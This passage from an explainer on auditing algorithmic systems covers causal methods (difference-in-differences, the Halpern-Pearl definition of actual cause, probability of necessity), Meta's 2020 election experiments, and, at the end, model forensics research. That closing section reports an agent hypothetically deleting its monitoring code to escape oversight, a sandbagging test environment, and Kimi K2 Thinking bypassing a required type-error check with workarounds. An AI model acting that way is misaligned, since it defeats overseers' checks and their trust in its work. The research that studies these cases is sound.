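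A new manager could also cause a break. But the researchers found most breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, and hundreds of stations are unlikely to have changed managers in the same few months. To reduce false alarms, they looked for stations where several measures of pricing behaviour broke within about four weeks of each other.

Assad and colleagues then examined margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. They reported that adoption raised margins, but only at stations with a local competitor. In an earlier working paper, they had looked more closely at places with exactly two stations. Margins there did not change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

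If the software only helped each owner calculate a better price, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, and Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, interpret it the same way.

### Difference-in-differences

An auditor who knows which stations adopted the software can compare how margins changed in the two groups. The method is called difference-in-differences:

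effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The margins in this example are in cents per litre.

| Stations (invented) | Margin before | Margin after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopters | 8.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Others | 7.5 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Comparing the two groups afterwards would give an effect of 1.3 cents, but the adopters already had higher margins. Comparing the adopters before and after would give 1.5 cents, but margins rose elsewhere too. Subtracting the other group's rise from the adopters' rise corrects for both problems and gives 0.8 cents.

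This result is correct only if the adopters' margins would also have risen by 0.7 cents without the software. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. If most of the adopters were in growing suburbs where margins would have risen by 1.2 cents anyway, the software added only 0.3 cents. The auditor can check whether the two groups' margins moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but the trends could still have separated when the software was adopted.

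One reason they might separate is that owners choose when to buy the software. If they tend to buy it after a bad year, many of those stations would have recovered anyway, and the calculation would count the recovery as an effect of the software. It would do the same with the effect of a shop renovation if adopters also renovated in the month they bought the software.

Mistakes about who adopted usually make the effect look smaller. Suppose the software adds one cent to margins, but 10% of the supposed adopters don't have it and 20% of the others do. The groups then differ by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 cents. The auditor should not use a jump in margins to identify the adopters, because that would guarantee that margins appear to rise with adoption.

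Assad and colleagues dealt with the owners' choices by using the decisions of company headquarters. If headquarters adopts the software, its stations become more likely to use it, whatever the conditions at each one. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. In its simplest form the calculation is:

effect = difference in average margin / difference in share of adopters

Suppose 60% of stations use the software in companies whose headquarters adopted it, compared with 10% in other companies. If margins rose by 0.4 cents more in the first group than in the second, the estimated effect of the software is 0.4 / (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.8 cents. The calculation fails if headquarters affected margins in some other way, for example by ordering all its stations to raise prices when it bought the software.

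### Experiments without the platform's help

Experiments can avoid many of these problems because the auditor decides who receives which treatment. The simplest experiments on an online platform use automated test accounts. For example, an auditor might create 40 accounts that watch cooking videos and have 20 of them also watch one video about vaccines each day. If those 20 later receive more recommendations for false medical claims than the other 20, the vaccine videos are probably the reason.

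An auditor who uses automated test accounts controls everything the accounts do and needs no records from the company. The accounts can show what a platform recommends, but the auditor needs real people to find out how the recommendations affect them, because a program has no opinions to change. The platform may also recognise the accounts as automated and treat them differently.

Researchers can experiment with real users through a browser extension that rearranges a page after the platform has sent it but before the user sees it. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model assessed the posts in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. The extension raised posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes in some participants' feeds and lowered them in others'. This changed participants' feelings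 towards the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

Such an extension can rearrange only the posts the platform has sent, and it doesn't work in the platform's phone app. It also changes only the volunteers' feeds, while everyone they follow keeps the usual feed.

### The 2020 election studies

Platforms can run much larger experiments. For the 2020 US election, Meta and university researchers changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw and measured the effect on their behaviour and opinions. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, one experiment removed reshared posts, and another replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the chronological-feed study had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and about as many on Instagram. Tech Policy Press'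 *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that some people had suggested a chronological feed as a way to reduce polarisation.

Meta staff were among the authors, so the terms of the collaboration matter. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say. The researchers still relied on Meta to supply the data and run the experiments.

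The chronological feed considerably changed what people saw. According to UT Austin, it increased political content, content from untrustworthy sources, and content from moderate friends, and it reduced uncivil content. But one of the project's researchers told Stars and Stripes (2023) that the team had found very little effect on people's attitudes or on how much they said they took part in politics.

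A later paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, similarly found that removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or several other outcomes. The Instagram part alone involved 25,925 people.

"No detectable effect" leaves room for a small one. If an experiment has n people in each of two groups, and a share p of them would normally vote, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting is about:

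2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 10,000 people in each group and a normal turnout of 70%, the smallest change in turnout that an experiment would usually detect is 1.8 percentage points. It would usually miss an effect half that size, which would amount to 900,000 votes among 100 million eligible voters. An auditor should report the range of effects that the experiment does not rule out, especially for a system that reaches a whole country.

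### A comparison feed that changed

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and Guess and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023. They used the algorithmic feed as the control and reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller fraction of it than of the chronological feed.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the control condition changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, though they warned that a different ranking system might have given different results.

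Bagchi and colleagues used another dataset from Meta to count how often users viewed news from more than a thousand sources. After election day, the share of these views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24%. They conclude that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed's share, 40.9% smaller, would then be 5.9%. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 5.9 / 0.76 = 7.8%. That is still less than the chronological feed's share, but only 22% less, so the difference would have been about half as large.

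This calculation assumes that the emergency changes caused the entire 24% fall and were active throughout the experiment. Neither assumption is certain. The 24% comes from a comparison over time without a control group, so a change in what publishers posted could also have contributed to the fall. A surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently.

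*We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes some of the changes. It draws on a leaked memo, which Jackson helped write, by investigators for the US House committee on the attack of 6 January 2021. The memo covers 12 of the 63 measures. One reduced the reach of posts containing keywords linked to claims of voter fraud. Meta switched it off on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended, and back on after 6 January. Another demoted publishers with low news-quality scores. Meta ended many of the policies based on those scores after the election.

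The experiment is still a valid comparison between the chronological feed and the feeds Meta provided in those three months, because Meta assigned people at random and the emergency changes did not undo that. But its result is an average over different versions of the algorithm, so it does not show how Facebook's ordinary algorithm compares with a chronological feed, which is what readers wanted to know. Suppose the chronological feed adds two percentage points of untrustworthy content in an ordinary month and five in a month with emergency measures. An experiment with one ordinary month and two emergency months would find an average of four points, which is not the effect in either kind of month.

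If Meta had published the date of every change, the researchers could have analysed each period separately. They could also have checked the 24% figure with difference-in-differences, comparing how the two groups' feeds changed after the election. The chronological group's feed would show how much the supply of untrustworthy posts had changed, because the algorithm did not rank that feed.

The dispute matters partly because Meta had used the study to argue that its platforms have less influence on politics than many people believe. Alongside the criticism, *Science* published an editorial accepting that the emergency measures may have influenced the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The study's researchers, some of whom worked for Meta, replied that they stand by their methods and results. Jackson reports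 that they also noted their earlier caution that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested.

Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could improve its public image by changing its algorithm while it knows researchers are studying it, though they do not accuse Meta of manipulating the experiment. The researchers who ran the experiment had registered it in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the feed.

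### Performative power

The election studies tested particular changes to a feed. A regulator may want to know how much a platform could change its users' behaviour if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this ability:

P = max over f of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the set of users, |U| is their number, and the sum runs over every user u.
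- f is an action the platform could take, such as a new way to rank results.
- z(u) describes the user's behaviour now, and z_f(u) describes what it would be if the platform took action f.
- dist is the distance between the two, such as the difference in hours of viewing. E is the expected value where chance plays a part.

(The original uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

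The measure uses distances, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel out, as they would in an average effect. If a new ranking makes one user watch ten more hours of political videos a month, makes another watch ten fewer, and leaves two others unaffected, the average effect is zero but the average distance is five hours.

Only one of these potential outcomes can occur for each user, so the individual distances are unknown. But the average distance is at least as large as the difference between group averages, which an experiment can measure. The platform could also take actions that nobody has tested. Any single experiment therefore gives a lower bound on P.

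Hardt and colleagues obtained a first bound from existing research on search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per appearance, a 21% increase over the second-position average of about 0.0233.

To measure such an effect directly, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged search results at random. More than 80 people used it for five months and made about 57,000 searches on Google and Bing. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, the result lost 42% of its clicks on average. When it moved the result down two places, the loss was more than half. If the first result was normally clicked in 40% of searches (an invented figure), a loss of 42% would mean P is at least 0.17 clicks per search.

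The researchers chose this test because of a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. When the extension combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the first result lost 66% of its clicks in searches where these normally appear.

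The experiment was smaller than the number of searches suggests, because each participant made about 700 on average. The results are much better evidence about those people's habits than about how habits vary across the population. The extension also changed individual searches at random. If Google put worse results first every day, people might learn to look further down the page, and the effect on clicks could shrink.

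Hardt and colleagues see P as a way to identify markets that deserve a closer look. They treat power and harm as separate questions, so a high value of P doesn't mean that a platform has harmed anyone.

### When the effect reaches the comparison group

A spillover occurs when treating one person or firm changes the outcome for another. Spillovers are the most serious threat to all of these methods because they affect the people or firms that should show what would have happened without the system. For their bound from advertising data, Hardt and colleagues explicitly assume that the advertisements one person sees do not influence what another person clicks on.

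In the invented petrol example, margins at the other stations rose by 0.7 cents. Suppose 0.3 of that came from owners who noticed their neighbours' higher prices and raised their own. Without the software, margins would have risen by only 0.4 cents. The software's true effect was 1.1 cents at the adopting stations and 0.3 at the others, but difference-in-differences estimates 0.8 for the adopters and does not measure the effect on the others.

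A standard experiment could have missed the effect found in the real petrol study. The working paper's results suggest that if researchers had given the software to one randomly chosen station in each pair, they would have found no change in margins. They might have concluded that the software was harmless, although margins rose by 28% where both stations used it. The effect depends on how many competitors have the software as well as on whether a particular station does.

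The election experiments have a similar limit. Participants who switched to a chronological feed still saw posts from friends, politicians and news publishers who wrote for the usual algorithm. If the algorithm promotes angry posts, publishers may write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. Changing the feeds of some 20,000 people would barely affect what publishers write. The experiments can estimate what happens when one person leaves the algorithmic feed, but a country where nobody used it could be quite different.

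The emergency measures could have spilled over in the same way. When the algorithm showed a false claim to fewer people, fewer people could reshare it, so it probably reached fewer chronological feeds as well. In that case both groups saw less untrustworthy content, and a comparison between them would underestimate how well the measures worked.

Researchers can measure spillovers by varying the share of people who receive the treatment. In this example, they test a new feed in towns where people mostly interact with their neighbours. In some towns nobody gets the new feed, in some a random half of residents do, and in the rest everyone does. The numbers are average scores for hostility to the other party.

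| Share of the town with the new feed (invented) | Users with the new feed | Users with the old feed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 50 |
| Half | 54 | 52 |
| Everyone | 57 | |

An ordinary experiment corresponds to the middle row and would measure an effect of two points. But users with the old feed in those towns are two points more hostile than people in towns without the new feed. If everyone gets the new feed, hostility rises by seven points.

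Assigning treatment by town rather than by person makes an experiment less precise, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If each town has m people and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of people divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 200 towns of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 20,000 people give about as much precision as 3,400 unrelated people.

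Towns are also a poor way to group people when an effect spreads through online friendships, which often link people in different towns. Some of the effect will reach the comparison towns, and researchers who ignore this will usually underestimate the effect. If a system changes what national newspapers publish, there may be no separate groups to compare.

Studies of language have the same problem, because an author who has never used a language model may start to write "delve" after reading papers that others wrote with one. This imitation is a source of error for Kobak and colleagues, who are trying to measure how many authors use models, but it is part of the effect for an auditor who wants to know how models have changed scientific English. Both have to rely on texts from before November 2022, because no group of present-day authors can be assumed to be unaffected. Old papers preserve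 word frequencies, but most habits and opinions leave no such record, so an auditor who wants a baseline for them has to measure them before the system becomes widespread.

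## Deciding whether the system caused a particular event

Comparisons between groups show what a system tends to cause. After an incident, people also want to know whether the system was what philosophers call the "actual cause" of that particular event. For example, a company may know that its agents rarely expose passwords but still need to find out which agent exposed a particular password.

### The but-for test

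The usual first question is whether the event would have happened without the action. If not, the action passes the but-for test, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes as the standard test in law. In the earlier office example, the accountant would not have repaired the link if the agent had not renamed the invoices, so the renaming passes.

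Tools that look for faults in groups of agents often use the same idea. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

The test fails when an event is over-determined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each put a file containing the same password into a folder that the company's website publishes at midnight. If A had not done so, the files from B and C would still have exposed the password. The same is true of B and of C, so none of the three actions passes the test, even though together they exposed the password.

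The test also gives the wrong result in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts just before another would have. Suppose the website publishes files immediately and rejects duplicates. A's file appears at 14:00:00. The files from B and C arrive a second later, and the site rejects them. Without A, B's file would have exposed the password instead, so the test doesn't count A's action as a cause, even though A's file exposed the password.

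An auditor could make the test work here by defining the event as exposure at exactly 14:00:00, but then anything that affected the timing, such as a slow network connection, would count as a cause of the exposure.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles both cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It starts with a model, which consists of variables and equations that show how they depend on one another. In the midnight case, A, B and C equal 1 if that agent puts its file in the folder, and E equals 1 if the password becomes public:

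E = max(A, B, C)

The symbols in the definition have these meanings:

- M is the model, and u is the set of outside circumstances that the model takes as given.
- X is the candidate cause, which can be one variable or several, and x is its actual value.
- φ is the event, and ¬φ means that it does not happen.
- (M, u) ⊨ means that what follows is true in the model under those circumstances. Square brackets contain interventions, so [X ← x′] sets X to x′.

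X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The candidate and the event both happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- **AC2.** For some other value x′ of the candidate, the event would not have happened, provided that some set of other variables W stays frozen at its actual values w: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. The set W can be empty.
- **AC3.** The candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

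Without AC3, uploading the password and sending a polite email would together count as a cause. If X is a single variable and W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any action that passes the but-for test is a cause under this definition.

In the midnight case, all three agents uploaded the file and the password became public, so AC1 holds. For AC2, the auditor first sets A to 0. B and C are still 1, and freezing them keeps them there, so E remains 1. Setting any two agents to 0 also leaves E at 1. E falls to 0 only when the auditor sets all three to 0. AC3 then holds because no smaller group satisfies AC2. The three uploads are therefore jointly the cause, and each is part of a cause.

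The earlier versions of the definition let the auditor change the other variables as well as freeze them. If the auditor sets B and C to 0, the exposure depends on A, so A is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so are B and C. Halpern sees some merit in both verdicts. The modified version has the advantage of distinguishing this case from one in which each agent exposes a third of the password and an intruder needs all three parts. In that second case, each agent passes the but-for test and is a cause by itself.

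Pre-emption needs a more detailed model, because the auditor has to represent whose file appeared. Let PA, PB and PC equal 1 if the website publishes that agent's file:

- PA = A
- PB = 1 if B = 1 and PA = 0
- PC = 1 if C = 1 and both PA and PB are 0
- E = max(PA, PB, PC)

In fact PA was 1, and PB and PC were 0. To test A, the auditor sets A to 0 and freezes PB and PC at 0. No file appears, so E is 0 and A is a cause. To test B, the auditor sets B to 0, but A's file still appears. Freezing PA at its actual value of 1 does not change that. B is therefore not a cause, and neither is C. Nor is either of them part of a cause, because AC3 excludes any group that contains A, which is already a cause by itself.

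The auditor needs evidence for the frozen values, such as the website's log of rejected files, because a transcript may not record whether a command took effect. In *Audita*, which presents a method for dividing responsibility among agents, Du and Chen (2026) constructed pairs of incidents with identical transcripts that differed only in whether a second command had taken effect. Every method that read only the transcripts gave the same verdict on both incidents, so each was wrong about one incident in the pair. Their own method first checks which commands took effect and discards the rest.

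The definition also limits how much credit a safeguard can be given. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the earlier versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, but under the modified version it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision. Likewise, before crediting a password filter with a month without leaks, an operator should check whether any agent tried to publish a password that month.

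*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) argues that the Halpern-Pearl approach can pick out odd causes when several agents act in sequence. In its example, putting an antidote into the water counts as a cause of the victim's death by poison. The paper proposes a stricter version of AC3 that also applies to the variables in W.

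### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an action came to passing the but-for test:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that the auditor must change before the event depends on the action. If the action is not a cause, its degree is 0. Chockler and Halpern use the original definition, so each agent in the midnight case can have its own degree. The exposure depends on A only after the auditor changes B and C, so k is 2 and A's degree is 1/3.

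| Situation (invented) | Cause under the modified definition | k for A | Degree for A | Degree for B and for C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three files go public at midnight | The three agents jointly | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each agent exposes a necessary third of the password | Each agent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A's file appears first | A | 0 or 2 | 1 or 1/3 | 0 |

The last row has two values because the frozen situation is strange. B's file arrives when no other copy is on the site, yet the site rejects it. If the auditor allows this situation, nothing else has to change and A's degree is 1. If not, the auditor must suppose that B and C never uploaded their files, which gives 1/3. Du and Chen adapt the measure to the modified definition by dividing 1 by the total number of variables in X and W. In this model, that is 1 / (1 + 2), also 1/3.

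The degrees need not add up to 1, although they happen to in the midnight case, so an insurer could not use them directly to divide up a bill. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, and the total is 11/6. In one won by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The degrees are more useful for deciding what to repair. In cases without pre-emption, a degree of 1 means that correcting that action alone would have prevented the event, while 1/3 means that two other corrections were also necessary. With pre-emption, A can have a degree of 1 even though B's file would have exposed the password if A had done nothing.

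The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the companies are jointly the cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition, although Halpern notes that the law would typically hold the smaller one partly responsible too.

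An effect that builds up from thousands of small actions may have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation and concludes that the outcome can be attributed only to the agents together. Because no single agent caused the outcome, better records would not identify one.

Even when the event is clear, the calculation soon becomes too large. Du and Chen's program took about a second to test eight candidates, and each additional candidate doubled the time. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks. For an incident with hundreds of agents, like the intrusion into Hugging Face, the auditor first needs a short list of candidates.

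### Missing safeguards and unread alerts

The password would have stayed secret if the company had installed a filter that checks files before publication. Let F equal 1 if there is a filter:

E = max(A, B, C) × (1 − F)

There was no filter, so F was 0. Setting F to 1 prevents the exposure, so the missing filter passes the but-for test, although no individual agent does. The missing filter's degree of responsibility is 1, and each agent's is 1/3.

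But many other omissions pass too. The website's owner could have installed a filter, and so could the company that rents out the server. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss the same problem with a homeowner whose flowers die in hot weather because nobody waters them. Some philosophers, including Beebee and Moore, say that omissions are never causes, while Lewis and Schaffer count them as genuine causes. Dowe and Hall give them a secondary status. For McGrath, whether a neighbour's failure to water the flowers is a cause depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them.

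To represent these views, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. They add to AC2 the condition that the imagined situation must be at least as normal as what really happened. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, a world in which she does so is normal enough to count, so her failure to water them is a cause. A stranger's failure to water them is not a cause, because nobody expected the stranger to do it.

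McGrath's view is the most practical for an audit, because the auditor can look up who had a duty to do what. Du and Chen similarly include an omission in the model only if somebody had a duty to act. The duty has to be specific and known beforehand. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" would be circular, because deciding who broke it requires already knowing who caused the problem.

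Attributing an event to an unread alert requires two further assumptions, that a reader would have acted on the alert and that the action would have come in time. If there was a 50% chance that a reader would have acted, and an 80% chance that the action would then have worked, reading the alert would have had a 40% chance of preventing the event. OpenAI's responders did investigate the alert of 27 June, so the omission to examine in that case is the decision not to stop the run.

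Looking for a single cause tends to miss either the mistake or the failure to catch it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in groups of agents, attributes a failure to the checker if an agent invents a fact and the checker misses it. Du and Chen would count both as causes. They ran groups of agents on school mathematics problems and deliberately introduced some faults. In 138 of 145 incidents, the causes included both an agent that had solved a problem wrongly and the agent responsible for combining the answers.

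People who list the possible culprits can also leave out a party whose failure to act caused the event. Du and Chen simulated 74 accidents in which a machine struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent the required command to halt. When the list omitted the party that should have sent the command, language models acting as judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs. In a separate test on accidents with no culprit, the judges blamed somebody every time, even though they could answer "none". Du and Chen's own method made no errors on these simulations, but they had derived the correct answers from the same kind of definition that the method uses. The result is therefore evidence that the program calculates correctly, but not that the definition is right.

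### People who act on a system's advice

Often a system only gives advice and a person carries it out. Suppose an agent tells an employee that a file is safe to publish, and she publishes it. If she would not have published it without the advice, the agent's advice and her decision both pass the but-for test. If she had already decided to publish, the advice was not a cause. To find out which is true, the auditor could check what she did with similar files before she started using the agent.

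Some legal theorists treat a later human decision differently. Chockler and Halpern cite an example from Hart and Honoré in which one man drops a lit cigarette near a forest. Just as the small fire is about to go out, another man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern reply that the cigarette was not a cause if the second man would have started a fire anyway, but was a cause if he acted only because he saw the flames.

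Whether somebody is to blame also depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it)

The sum runs over the situations that the person considered possible before acting. If the employee thought there was a 2% chance that the file contained a password, and publishing it would make her fully responsible in that case, her degree of blame is 0.02. If she should have opened the file and would have seen the password there, the auditor can instead use what she ought to have known, which makes her degree of blame 1. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) likewise consider what the person and the AI system could each be expected to know. They argue that methods based on actual causes alone tend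 to put too much blame on whoever contributed most to the outcome.

Separating cause from fault also protects agents that follow the rules from blame. A malicious person could make an agent they control do harm only after it receives a harmless message from another agent, which would make that message a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 such incidents, and the innocent agent was a genuine cause in all of them. Their method never found that agent culpable, because a finding of culpability requires evidence that the agent broke one of its own duties.

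### The choice of variables and of what is normal

A common objection to the whole approach is that the verdict depends on how the auditor builds the model. Halpern gives an example with a forest fire, and the same thing happens in the midnight case. The events of that night stay the same in each of these models:

| Variables in the model (invented) | Cause under the modified definition |
|---|---|
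| The three uploads | The three agents jointly |
| The uploads, and one variable for each possible combination of them | Each agent |
| The uploads, and one variable for "B or C uploaded the file and A did not" | Only A |

In the last model, the extra variable is 0 because A did upload the file. When the auditor holds it at 0 and sets A to 0, the exposure disappears. B and C are not even parts of a cause. If A came from a different supplier, a company with something to gain could use this model to shift the blame.

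Halpern sees this sensitivity as an advantage. Including such a variable means that one cares how the event came about, which here means only whether A was involved. His *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) acknowledges, however, that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse. Halpern and Pearl concede in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice is partly subjective and depends on the model's purpose. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that whoever builds a model must justify it.

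The justification can come from evidence. In the pre-emption case, PB represents an event the auditor can check, because the website logged its rejection of B's file. No such event at midnight gave A's file priority over the others, so the auditor has no good reason to single A out. If several models are reasonable, the auditor should report the verdict under each and explain which fact would decide between them.

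Critics similarly object that causation should be objective and should not depend on judgements about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none when she needs one. Departmental rules allowed only the assistants to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants on average rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 and the same claim about the assistant at −1.2, although the problem depended equally on both actions.

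Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations are objective. Once the auditor has chosen suitable variables, experiments can test what happens when one changes. Choosing one cause from several is a different task. People often do it to identify what they should correct, so rules and expectations can reasonably influence the choice. People can also give reasons for and against a claim about what is normal.

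An auditor therefore needs to state the standard alongside the verdict. When Du and Chen changed only the duties in their simulations and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The rule about normality also needs care in cases of pre-emption, because it could exclude the frozen situation in which the website rejects the only copy of the file. A would then no longer count as a cause under the modified definition.

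### The probability of necessity

In the models so far, each action has a definite result, but an agent may behave differently each time it runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests a step by having the agent choose it again many times and measuring how often the outcome changes. If the agent runs on a model that the auditor cannot control exactly, such a test gives a probability instead of a definite answer.

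Sometimes the auditor cannot rerun anything and has only statistics. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a company's chatbot about a bill, and 20 of them miss the payment deadline. Among 1,000 similar customers who ask the staff, 5 miss it. One of the 20 wants to know whether she would have paid on time without the chatbot.

The probability of necessity (PN), which Tian and Pearl discuss in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), is the probability that an event would not have happened without the exposure, given that both happened. In the notation of potential outcomes:

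PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | exposed, Y = 1)

Here Y is 1 if the customer misses the deadline, and Y(0) is what would have happened with the staff. If p₁ is the risk with the chatbot and p₀ the risk without it, then under two assumptions:

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.020 − 0.005) / 0.020 = 0.75

One assumption is no confounding, meaning that the chatbot's customers would have had the same risk as the others if they had asked the staff. Then about 5 of them would have missed the deadline anyway. If customers with complicated bills tend to choose the chatbot, that number might be 12, and PN would be only 8 / 20, or 0.4.

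The other assumption, monotonicity, is that the chatbot never helps anyone pay on time who would have been late after asking the staff. If it does, it must have caused more than 15 of the 20 missed deadlines. At the extreme, it helps all 5 customers who would have been late pay on time and makes 20 others late, so PN is 1. Tian and Pearl's bounds, reproduced in *Causality in the Can* (2024), give the same range, from 0.75 to 1. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) confirms that even a randomised experiment generally gives only a range without such an assumption.

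Chance adds further uncertainty because 20 and 5 are small numbers. Even if both assumptions hold, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval for PN of about 0.34 to 0.91.

Chockler and Halpern reach the same formula from their definition of blame. A farmer sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbours' risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and one of them catches a cold. In their model, the spray never protects anyone, so the probability that it made the difference is 10/30, or 1/3. If a cold costs $300, this suggests damages of $100.

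Even an exact figure of 0.75 would not show why any one customer missed the deadline. It is an average over the 20 customers, and an auditor cannot tell from the statistics alone which 15 the chatbot made late and which 5 would have been late anyway, though the transcripts might show this. The probability is higher than 0.75 for a customer who followed a wrong date from the chatbot, and lower for one who received the right date and forgot it.

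PN can also miss harms that the chatbot did cause. Suppose the 5 customers would have been late anyway because the payment page was going to fail on the last day. The chatbot gave 3 of them the wrong date, so they never tried to pay. This is another case of pre-emption. The chatbot's mistake was the actual cause of 18 of the 20 missed deadlines, but PN is still 0.75 because only 15 of the 20 customers would otherwise have paid on time.

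## Finding out why the system acted

An auditor may know that an agent's action caused an event but not why the agent took it, and the remedy often depends on the reason. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating such cases, points out that the agent may only have been trying to make the program faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them would be enough, but an agent that deleted the code to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

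The post calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly went against the user's intentions.

These definitions seem to assume that a model has intentions like a person's, which may be wrong. One part of a model's computation might produce an action while another part represents disapproval of it. The post therefore uses "motivation" for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations. Saying that a model prefers easy work, for example, means predicting that it will take shortcuts more often when the proper method takes longer, and an experiment can test that prediction.

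### Hypotheses first, then experiments

The same researchers describe a method in *Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The investigator first reads the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then tests them by changing the prompt or the environment and running the model again. The post calls this work model forensics and stresses that an investigation may clear the model as well as incriminate it.

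The researchers practised on six simulated environments in which models do something worrying. One is close to an existing test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The model receives maths problems along with documents about what will happen to it if it scores too well. DeepSeek R1 often read the documents as an instruction to do badly, so its low scores may not have been an attempt to avoid those consequences. The post suggests that models learn in training to treat everything in a task as relevant to it, so a surprising document can look like a hint.

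Another environment led to a longer investigation. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up an automatic check that would block any new change to a software library while the library contained type errors (places where the code uses the wrong kind of data). The library already had many such errors, so the check blocked the model's own change. Kimi could fix them all or break its instructions with a workaround, and it used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often mentioned how much work it would take to fix the errors, and sometimes claimed that its approach was more proper than the user's.

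The researchers turned each possible explanation into a prediction.

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it uses workarounds less often | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knew that the user would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss the problem | It did not |

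They concluded that Kimi tends to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The third result is the weakest. Kimi may have recognised the review as a test or failed to understand the choice. It may also have known that the user would disapprove but not tried to hide anything.

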